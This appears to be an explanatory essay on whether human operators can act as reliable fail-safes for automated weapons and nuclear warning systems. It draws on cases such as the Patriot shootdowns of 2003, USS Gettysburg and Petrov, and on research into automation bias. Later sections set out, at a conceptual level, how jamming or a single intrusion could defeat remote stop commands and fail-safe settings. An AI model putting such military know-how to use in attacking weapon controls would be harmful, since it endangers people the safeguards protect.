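On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Lewis and colleagues report that on Russian radar it looked much like a Trident missile from an American submarine, and that the warning system quickly classed it as one. Within minutes, President Boris Yeltsin had one of the three briefcases for authorising a nuclear launch in front of him. He and the chief of the General Staff discussed the rocket by phone for several minutes, until its path showed that it would land outside Russia.

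The sensors had correctly detected a rocket, and a second one would only have confirmed that. The operators needed to know what the rocket was for. Norway had explained this a month earlier in a letter to neighbouring countries that gave the launch site, the range of dates and the predicted landing zone. Lewis and colleagues think the letter most likely went astray before it reached the radar operators. People can use knowledge that a machine lacks only if someone gives it to them. Without the letter, the Russians relied on tracking the rocket a little longer.

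The case also casts doubt on the reasoning that served Petrov so well, that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. By that reasoning, a single missile is even less likely to be the start of a war. But some Russians reasonably worried that this one might explode at high altitude, blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse and clear the way for a larger attack. Judging whether an attack makes sense depends on a theory about the enemy, which can be wrong.

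### Could a rule have done the same?

Scharre asks what an autonomous system would have done in Petrov's place and answers, "Whatever it was programmed to do." That is true, but it leaves open what a sensible programmer would have written. The programmer might, for example, have had the system treat any report of fewer than 20 missiles as a fault until radar confirmed it, which would have handled Petrov's alarm correctly.

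But someone would have had to imagine such an alarm beforehand. The causes of false alarms are often obvious afterwards. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. Everyone knew where the moon was, and everyone knew about the date line when crossing it shut down the F-22s' computers, but the designers had not thought through how these things would affect their systems.

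A more general rule, that two different kinds of sensor must agree, needs much less foresight. The designer does not have to predict sunlight on clouds, test software on a live screen or a worn-out chip, only that some part will eventually fail. This rule would have stopped the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and comparing sensors already did much to stop the first two. That weakens the case for flexible human judgement, since three of its most famous examples needed only a cross-check.

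Following the rule takes time, though, and Hart and Goldwater note that missiles from submarines could destroy many of the radars and command posts while officers were still waiting for confirmation. The Russians also could not have used the rule to work out what the Norwegian rocket was for. And an enemy who learns a fixed rule can plan around it, for instance by opening with 19 missiles against a system that ignores fewer than 20. Petrov's reasoning had the same weakness, but an enemy could not count on the next duty officer to reason the same way.

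The changes that followed June 1980 suggest how people and rules can work together. NORAD added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data that went into them, and it stopped sending test messages in the format of a real attack. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's figures with data direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also issued procedures for confirming a warning before anyone moved forces, according to a Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive. People had caught the error, and engineers and commanders then turned what those people had noticed into routine checks. On this view, a person is most valuable the first time a fault appears. Whether a modern AI system could also cope with a fault nobody has seen before is a separate question (see *Whether a machine can supply the flexible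 judgement*).

### When people reject a true warning

People who are free to disbelieve a machine can also disbelieve it when it is right. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii detected a large formation of aircraft and phoned in a report. The officer who took the call knew that American bombers were due from California, and he told the soldiers not to worry. Less than an hour later the aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor.

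That officer did several of the things Petrov did. He compared the radar report with what he knew from other sources, found an innocent explanation and raised no alarm. He had good reasons, and the American bombers he knew about did arrive that morning, but his conclusion was wrong.

The controllers had dealt well with false data in June 1980, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. Officers busy looking for a broken chip may be slow to notice real missiles.

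Operators who become more sceptical of warnings will usually dismiss more true ones as well as more false ones. How sceptical they should be therefore depends on the consequences of each mistake. There is a strong case for leaning towards disbelief when the warning is nuclear, because launching on a false alarm would start the war that the system exists to deter, and launching on a true one would not save the cities under attack. But an air-defence crew that wrongly dismisses an incoming missile may lose the people it is protecting.

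### Why the famous cases give no success rate

To calculate how often people catch a machine's errors, researchers would need a list of all the errors, including those that people believed. No such list exists for nuclear warnings. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody had kept records of false messages caused by computer and communications failures, although NORAD thought they happened two or three times a year. A smaller false alert on 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012, when the National Security Archive published a memorandum about it. Petrov's story reached the West only because a Soviet general mentioned it in his memoirs in the 1990s. If Yarynich was right that alarms were frequent, other officers faced similar decisions that nobody has described.

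The best American figures cover January 1979 to June 1980. In those 18 months, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Four led to the next level, the threat assessment conference, and none reached the last, which would have brought in the president. Two of the four came from the computer faults of November 1979 and June 1980. The other two began with real objects, an old rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch.

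Even if all four count as successes, they prove very little, because a group that failed about half the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting all four right. The 147 smaller decisions are more informative, but a perfect record across them is still compatible with a failure rate of 2 per cent, or about three failures every 18 months. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, nevertheless told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action.

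Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, criticises this confidence in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which treats the false alerts as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* summarises his argument that the same alerts might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, when officers would have been more nervous. He also thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting deeper design faults. If he is right, officers handled the alerts successfully partly because they happened at calm times.

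The record is also biased, because if someone had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be no Chatham House study to include the case. Less catastrophic mistakes do leave a record. In September 1983, the same month as Petrov's decision, human decisions in the same armed forces led a Soviet fighter to shoot down an airliner, but stories about human judgement that include Petrov rarely mention it.

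Nobody has mistaken a real nuclear attack for a false alarm, because nobody has launched a nuclear attack since these warning systems came into use. Every warning of an attack has been false, so a person or machine that dismissed them all would have been right every time. These cases therefore cannot show whether the officers who dismissed warnings used good judgement or were simply reluctant to act.

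People sometimes recognise errors that nobody planned for. To find out how often, researchers have to study settings in which both real threats and faults occur, and count how many of each the operators identify correctly.

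## Why operators often fail to catch the error

Air-defence crews often have only seconds to tell real attacks from false alarms. Unlike the officers who watched for nuclear missiles, they do come under attack. The American Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are among the best-documented examples. They fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005) judged eight of those successful and the ninth probably successful. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

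### The two Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot operator sees icons on a screen rather than the aircraft themselves, and the icons show how the computers have classified each object, according to MIT Technology Review. Friendly aircraft should identify themselves by answering a coded signal through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF).

On 24 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified an approaching Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system did not correct the mistake. The battery still needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator gave it. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s.

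Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but it could not fire from a launcher on standby. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) says the commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," a step that commanders had added to give people more control. He meant only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby F/A-18.

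An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. He believes the board judged with hindsight and that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

Training had taught Patriot crews to trust the machine. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but nobody added this to the crews' training or procedures. Hawley quotes a description of the Patriot community's culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the key positions.

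The Defense Science Board adds that this largely automatic way of working suits a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the 60 or so batteries faced nine missiles amid 41,000 coalition sorties. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile. It would still have produced about eight false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so an operator who believed every alarm would have been wrong almost half the time. Believing every alarm would have been sensible if the same software had faced a thousand missiles.

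### Did people keep the damage small?

Scharre accepts that people failed to prevent either shootdown. But he argues that operators kept the two accidents from becoming mass friendly fire by quickly regaining control of the system and halting it.

Hawley describes the halt differently. The Air Force had operational control of the Patriot units, and after the second shootdown it forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that war, though no more ballistic missiles came within its reach. So people did stop the system, but the decisive order came from commanders in another service, nine days after the first deaths.

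An unsupervised Patriot might well have hit more aircraft in those nine days. Scharre points out that the conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown were likely to recur. The day after it, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and destroyed it, killing nobody. In training, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. The second shootdown is weaker evidence for Scharre's point because the false missile was a single track, so an unsupervised battery would probably have fired at it and then stopped.

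The case therefore supports intervention by commanders more strongly than approval by an operator at the console. The operator had seconds and approved the wrong shot, while commanders had days and could see that something was wrong because an aircraft was missing. Commanders could still stop a weapon with nobody at the console if they could reach it and switch it off, but it could do a great deal of harm in nine days.

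### Two cruisers, 36 years apart

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner.

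Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Fogarty attributed the error to stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expected an attack unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit that expectation. The crew introduced the error, even though Aegis had data that could have corrected it. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. That supports Scharre's point that people in the same situation reach different conclusions, but one captain's misjudgment was enough to bring down the airliner.

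On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, fired at two F/A-18s from its own strike group in the Red Sea. Its crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it. The second missile missed the other jet by one or two aircraft lengths. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), an account of the Navy's investigation.

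This time the equipment was failing. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know IFF was down. Nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and observers on board believed that every friendly aircraft was already back on the carrier.

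A crew that thinks IFF is working will take a missing friendly signal as a sign of an enemy, which it would not do if it knew IFF was broken. The hidden fault therefore removed a safeguard and also gave the crew a reason to shoot.

Investigators still blamed the decision to fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their finding that it was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what the captain knew. The War Zone quotes their conclusion that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that nobody pressed the captain hard enough to reconsider. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

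The crew also did a poor job of stopping the failure once it had begun. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," and the strike group's legal officer noticed a friendly marking on what the crew had called a missile. Yet Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship fired both its missiles within about a minute, and it is unclear whether anyone prevented a third shot. If the crew had kept mistaking aircraft for enemy missiles, five minutes would have been enough time to shoot at many more.

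The IFF fault turned out to affect ships across the fleet, and the Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. If many of them had the fault, most of their crews evidently either coped with it or never faced the same combination of circumstances.

The *Vincennes* crew misread good data, and the *Gettysburg* crew failed to notice that some of theirs was missing. Both crews had been fighting and expected an attack. Petrov's knowledge of the wider situation led him to doubt a warning, but what these crews knew of theirs made a false threat more believable.

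We cannot infer from cases like these how often operators fail. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air-defence systems, examines the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns together with those of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. A list of shootdowns leaves out every crew that noticed the mistake and held fire. The nuclear record has the opposite bias, because it leaves out disasters. We need experiments to estimate failure rates and identify causes.

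### Why monitoring is harder than operating

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, including noticing when the automation has failed. The operator has to do the hardest part of the job with less practice than before.

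The first difficulty is sustaining attention. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Norman Mackworth, 1948) describes wartime research for the Royal Air Force on why radar operators missed submarines. People watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and had to report occasional double steps. They missed roughly one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

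People also miss a larger share of things that rarely appear. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for faults in a weapon, an operator will catch a smaller share of them as the weapon becomes more reliable. The total number of missed faults would still fall, as it did in the experiment, from 3.5 missed tools per hundred images to 0.3.

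A Patriot crew may wait through what Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley to investigate, called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The panic is a problem too, because busy people monitor badly. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel in a simulated flight while automation watched the engine gauges. People caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Without the steering and fuel tasks, they caught nearly all of them. People can therefore monitor automation well, at least in short sessions with little else to do, but the crews of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* had many other tasks.

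Operators' skills also fade. According to an Army briefing after the invasion, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". Hawley says that the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. Operators need both even when the machine does most of the work, because they have to intervene mainly in strange situations, which demand a better understanding of the system than routine ones do. Simulators are of limited help because instructors find it hard to rehearse extreme situations.

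Bainbridge's last irony is the hardest one to reconcile with the fail-safe argument. If a computer has the job because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can at best judge whether the result looks plausible. The Patriot operator could do little to check the computer's decision with only an icon and under ten seconds.

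Patriot's design made this worse. According to Hawley, its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft to hit. The mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking over. Hawley concludes that it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

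He is not neutral, since he argued in 1992 against using the automatic mode and the Army ignored him. But he acknowledges the limits of his field, saying that researchers can predict the kinds of mistakes operators will make but are very poor at predicting how many or when.

### Why people approve what the machine proposes

An operator can be awake, skilled and watching the right screen and still accept a wrong answer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, in which 80 students carried out a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that alerted them when the gauges needed attention. The students knew that the aid was usually right and that the gauges were always right.

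When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid on the same events. A crew makes a similar mistake when it misses a threat because no alarm sounds. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid about 65 per cent of the time. The approval of the shot at the Tornado was a similar mistake.

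These students had nothing at stake in the laboratory, but it is not clear that higher stakes would solve the problem. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people in total. Participants first saw pictures of civilians and of the devastation that a strike can cause. They then saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. Finally, they saw one of the images again without its mark, said whether it had been an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone.

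A robot then commented on each choice, and the participant could change it. The researchers had told participants that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision about 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, and their final answers only about 50 per cent.

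No lives were at stake in the experiment. Participants also saw the images so briefly that they had good reason to doubt their own memory, and it is sensible to defer to an adviser who may have seen more. An air-defence operator who has only an icon and ten seconds to decide is in a similar position, unlike an operator who can see a church in a live picture.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) examines who is most likely to defer, using a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from what they believed was a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who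 knew most.

This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators worse. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so participants who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, with no training in recognising aircraft and no commander waiting for an answer.

Doctors provide a better test of expertise because researchers can study them doing their real job. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, long experience helped: the inexperienced were right about 20 per cent of the time and the very experienced about 45 per cent. Even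 the very experienced therefore got most of these cases wrong, although radiologists have far longer than ten seconds to decide.

Organisations can rush operators even when the machine sets no deadline. In *"Lavender"* (+972 Magazine, 2024), Yuval Abraham reported on an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that their superiors pressed them for more targets. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, and sources said the main check was whether the target was male. They also said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

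If the officers' account is right, someone who approved 50 names a day would spend under 17 minutes on them and could expect five to be wrong. Neither the technology nor an urgent threat, such as an incoming missile, required a decision in 20 seconds. The weapon still had a person in the loop, but the quota removed most of that person's value as a fail-safe.

### How much a poor fail-safe is worth

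An operator who accepts most wrong recommendations may still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a battery with 20 missiles misidentifies a series of friendly aircraft as hostile. The operator must approve every shot and, like the students with the flight aid, accepts 65 per cent of wrong recommendations. If each decision is independent and the crew switches the battery off after the first refusal, it will fire fewer than two missiles at friendly aircraft on average, instead of the 20 it would fire without the operator.

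But the decisions may not be independent. Suppose instead that 65 per cent of operators believe the machine from start to finish and the other 35 per cent never do. The average is then 13 wrong missiles, although operators accept the same share of wrong recommendations. The experiments measure how many bad recommendations people accept, but the fail-safe argument also depends on whether someone who has accepted one is likely to accept the next.

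Whether an operator catches the error before firing again probably depends on what they learn after the first shot. If the screen reports that the system destroyed a missile, the mistake will look like a success and may strengthen the operator's trust. News of a lost aircraft should weaken that trust, but it has to arrive before the next decision. The *Gettysburg* fired its second missile about a minute after the first, while its crew were still convinced that they were under attack.

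### Which remedies have measured effects

Training can help operators catch an automated aid's errors if they see the aid fail during it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have. Merely warning people has a narrower effect. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that teaching students about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing events the aid failed to mention.

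The Army's experience with Patriot is less encouraging. After 2003 it taught crews to question the system's classifications and trained them on scenarios like the two shootdowns. It also revised the software and tested a larger command team, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage the job. In the 2006 test of these changes, friendly-fire errors like those of the war were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. He also found that the test crews were inadequately trained, so the test cannot show whether the new design would work with properly trained crews. Ten years later he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

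Changes to the interface also have some support. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested an aid that warned of ice on an aircraft, using 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half could see its confidence at each moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and was quicker to abandon a response that was not working. This result is among the more relevant because the participants were professionals doing a familiar and dangerous task. However, displaying the machine's confidence will help only if that confidence falls when the machine is wrong, and ARI worries that in learned systems it may not.

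Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Those who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who received the advice with an explanation, but they least liked the designs that helped most. Deciding first is not enough by itself, since everyone in the drone experiments did so and most still gave way when the robot disagreed.

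A more drastic method is to keep operators alert with false threats. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images so that screeners see them more often, and the rare-item experiments suggest why this should work. Inserting false threats into a live weapon system would be risky, since test data on a live display caused the false nuclear alarm of November 1979.

Adding a second person may do little if both people rely on the same machine. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, pairs of students missed as many events and followed as much bad advice as students working alone. Making people answer for their accuracy worked better. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that they would have to justify their performance, the students made fewer errors of both kinds. It is less clear whether this would help in combat, because an operator may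 fear blame both for shooting down a friend and for letting a missile through. Hawley warns that crews who trust the machine too little can also fail, especially when many missiles arrive at once.

Independent evidence ought to help most, because the operator can check the machine against it. It exposed the false nuclear alarm of 1979, but operators in the Patriot and *Gettysburg* cases repeatedly lacked it. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The Army's briefing asked for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft. Such a radio link might have saved the Tornado if someone had used it within ten seconds. The *Gettysburg*'s strike group had one, but a warning sent over it did not lead to a prompt order to cease fire.

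## When there is no time or no link for a person to intervene

Even an alert operator with good information cannot stop a weapon if the attack is over before they can react, or if they have no working link to the weapon. Armed forces give both problems as reasons for taking people out of the loop. A slower target or a clearer display can solve the first by giving the operator enough time, but extra time does not help an operator who has no link.

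### The parts of the delay

In the damage formula, d is the delay before someone or something stops a faulty weapon. If a supervisor has to do it, the delay has six parts:

d = signal + noticing + understanding + deciding + sending + obeying

| Part | What has to happen | How long it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Data from the weapon reach the supervisor | At least a quarter of a second through a satellite in geostationary orbit, going by the speed of light |
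| Noticing | The supervisor sees that something is wrong | 11 seconds for the pilots of Air France 447 |
| Understanding | The supervisor works out what is wrong | 8 minutes for one valve at Three Mile Island, 2 hours 20 minutes for another |
| Deciding | The supervisor chooses to stop the weapon | Seldom timed separately; the F-15E crew over Serbia noticed, understood and decided within 9 seconds |
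| Sending | The order travels to the weapon | At least another quarter of a second by the same satellite |
| Obeying | The weapon stops | Almost no time if someone cuts the power to a gun; a Harpy in flight may be impossible to recall |

The crash of Air France 447 shows that people can notice a fault and still misunderstand the situation. In June 2009 the airliner's speed indicators froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. According to Scharre, the pilots correctly identified the loss of the indicators 11 seconds later, when the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread what it was doing, put it into a stall and crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

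In these cases the radio link adds a fraction of a second to the delay, while the people add seconds, minutes or hours. A faster link would therefore save little time unless the operator also understood the situation sooner. Stopping a weapon usually takes less understanding than flying a damaged aircraft, so a simple order to cease fire would probably take less time than the responses recorded in aviation and nuclear power.

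Delay has a cost with a person in the loop too. The weapon stays silent while the person thinks, but the enemy keeps coming.

### How much time different attacks leave

While a person decides, an attacker covers a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. In ten seconds, a soldier running at 5 metres a second covers 50 metres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 3 kilometres, and a hypersonic one at 1,700 metres a second covers 17 kilometres.

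Rockets and mortar rounds arrive quickly, yet a person must still approve each target before the American C-RAM system fires. This is possible because the machine does nearly everything else, including blocking fire into a sector around any friendly aircraft. An operator quoted by Scharre says the person only verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The US designed C-RAM after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which Scharre thinks is why it has both an automatic safeguard and a human one.

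So a short flight time doesn't by itself rule out human approval. But Scharre was writing in 2016, and he doesn't say how many seconds the operator has or how often operators have refused a shot. The experiments on automation bias suggest that such a quick check could easily become a formality.

The number of incoming missiles causes more trouble than their speed. If a ship's radar detects missiles 27 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, they will arrive in 90 seconds. An officer who needs 9 seconds to check and approve each shot has plenty of time to respond to one missile, but can approve ten shots at most if there are twenty. The last few of those shots will come too late for an interceptor to reach its target. Saturation attacks like this are the main reason so many air and missile defences can switch to supervised automatic fire.

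The officer could instead approve all twenty shots at once. Switching to automatic mode does much the same thing, but also approves shots at whatever appears later. That difference mattered on 2 April 2003, when a Patriot battery in automatic mode fired at a missile that did not exist.

The Aegis warship system lets a captain make this choice in finer detail. It can track more than 100 targets at once and has four levels of autonomy, as the philosopher Jovana Davidovic explains in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022). The captain can set different levels for different kinds of threat, depending on where the ship is. Much of the human judgement then comes before the attack, as it does with other limits that people set in advance (see *Automatic limits that stop a weapon without waiting for a person*).

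Davidovic argues that whether a person improves such a system is a question of fact, and that in ship self-defence a person may not. If the system works better without a person, safety cannot be the reason for keeping one. She also warns that when operators are slow or disagree with the machine in tests, developers change the display until operators accept its correct answers more readily. This can shorten decision time enough for a person to be included, but it may also teach that person to agree with the machine.

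Attack drones in Ukraine often lose their radio link just before they hit, because of jamming or because they have dropped too low for the signal to reach them. Many can therefore finish the attack alone. Danylo Polozhukho, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said his unit's drones lock on to a target and steer themselves through the last metres, as the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал reported in *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. A person has already picked the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons by the usual definition.

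If a drone continues its attack after losing its link, a person can no longer call it off, even though the drone's camera gives the best view in the last seconds. The F-15E crew over Serbia saw the church clearly only 12 seconds before impact. If their link had failed three seconds earlier and the weapon had continued by itself, it would have flown to the coordinates they had received, and they would not have known about the church in time to call off the attack.

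Scharre called the military value of a fully autonomous weapon against people on foot "questionable, at best", because attacks on them leave the most time for a decision. He added that massed charges have not worked well since the invention of the machine gun. He also doubted that anyone would need such weapons where an enemy was jamming communications, since he expected the important targets there to be radars, missile launchers and airfields. But in Ukraine, jamming is common along the front line, where there are infantry. His point about speed still holds there, but a commander who has minutes to decide whether to attack soldiers may have no link to the weapon to carry out the decision.

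### What fast chess shows

Chess players have tested how much time a person needs to improve on a machine. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov started a form of the game in which a person and a computer play as a team. The computer suggests moves and finds blunders, and the person decides. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams beat both people and computers alone. But he added, citing the economist Tyler Cowen, that when players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and could make the team worse. He compares this with saturation attacks, in which operators cannot keep up.

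A person can correct the machine's bad moves but can also replace good ones with bad ones. Suppose a program makes one bad move in 100. Given plenty of time, its human partner corrects half of the bad moves and spoils one good move in 500, which over 10,000 moves removes 50 errors and adds about 20. In a hurry, the same person corrects a tenth of the bad moves and spoils one good move in 50, which removes 10 errors and adds nearly 200.

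The numbers are invented, but they also illustrate why a person becomes less useful as the machine improves. If the program makes a bad move only once in 1,000, even the unhurried partner removes 5 errors and adds 20. Scharre expected that as programs improved, people would need more and more time to be useful, until no amount was enough. Chess programs have become much stronger since he wrote, so his claim about mixed teams may no longer hold.

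Weapons differ from chess in ways that strengthen the case for human intervention. A chess program has complete information about the board and the rules never change, so it cannot face the kind of unforeseen situation that the fail-safe argument is about. With weapons, firing wrongly may also do far more harm than wrongly holding fire. Shooting down an airliner can kill hundreds of people, while refusing one shot may do no harm if a second weapon can still hit the incoming missile.

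Unlike a chess player, a supervisor can switch the whole system off after the first bad shot. Someone too slow to judge twenty shots one by one may still notice that the first hit a friendly aircraft. Fast chess is therefore good evidence against requiring a person to approve every shot under saturation, but much weaker evidence against having a supervisor at all.

### What a weapon does when the link fails

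A weapon that loses contact with its controllers has to do something, and its designers decide in advance what that will be. Scharre describes three settings for uncrewed vehicles:

- **Fail-safe:** the vehicle attacks only targets that a person approved earlier. It may defend itself by jamming or other non-lethal means.
- **Fail-dangerous:** it still attacks only approved targets, but it may use limited lethal force against anything that attacks it.
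- **Fail-deadly:** it may also attack new targets that no person has approved.

Suppose a drone is sent to destroy one approved radar and loses its link on the way. It then detects a second radar, and a fighter aircraft fires a missile at the drone. On the fail-safe setting, the drone destroys the first radar and tries to jam the missile. On fail-dangerous, it may also shoot at the fighter. On fail-deadly, it may destroy the second radar too, even if that radar belongs to an ally.

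The fail-safe setting limits harm less than its name suggests. According to Davidovic, the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can continue to its target if it loses its link in the last moments of flight. A person chose that target, but without the link nobody can abort the attack if a hospital ship sails into the missile's path.

The enemy has some control over which of these rules applies, because it can cut the link by jamming. Jamming a drone on the fail-safe setting stops it from attacking new targets, so the enemy has a good reason to jam it. Jamming one on the fail-deadly setting removes its supervisor, and the enemy can choose to do this when the drone is near troops on its own side or a crowded town. Neither setting is best in every situation. Scharre thinks limited self-defence may be justified and accepts that fail-deadly could sometimes be less risky for friendly forces.

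Someone might also cut the link deliberately to keep hackers from using it. Scharre calls this a strange choice. Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick, and the controllers could not then take the weapon back.

### A switch beside the weapon

Most weapons that now fire automatically under supervision are on ships, vehicles or bases with people on them. The supervisor's controls are wired, so jamming cannot block them. If the controls fail, someone can disable the weapon by hand. Scharre contrasts this with remote supervision, in which every order to stop has to pass through software.

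A switch that cuts the power to a launcher works whatever state the software is in, but a remote command to stop works only if the radio, the program that receives the command and the program that carries it out all function. One of these may be what has gone wrong. A hacker who makes the weapon fire at friendly forces can also make it ignore the command. That would be a common-mode failure, since a single intrusion would cause the attack and disable the safeguard.

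Suppose a remote stop command fails once in 1,000 routine tests, all run while the software is working properly. The command could fail far more often when the weapon is already misbehaving, which is when an operator would need it. Routine tests are a better guide to the reliability of a mechanical switch because a software fault does not affect the switch.

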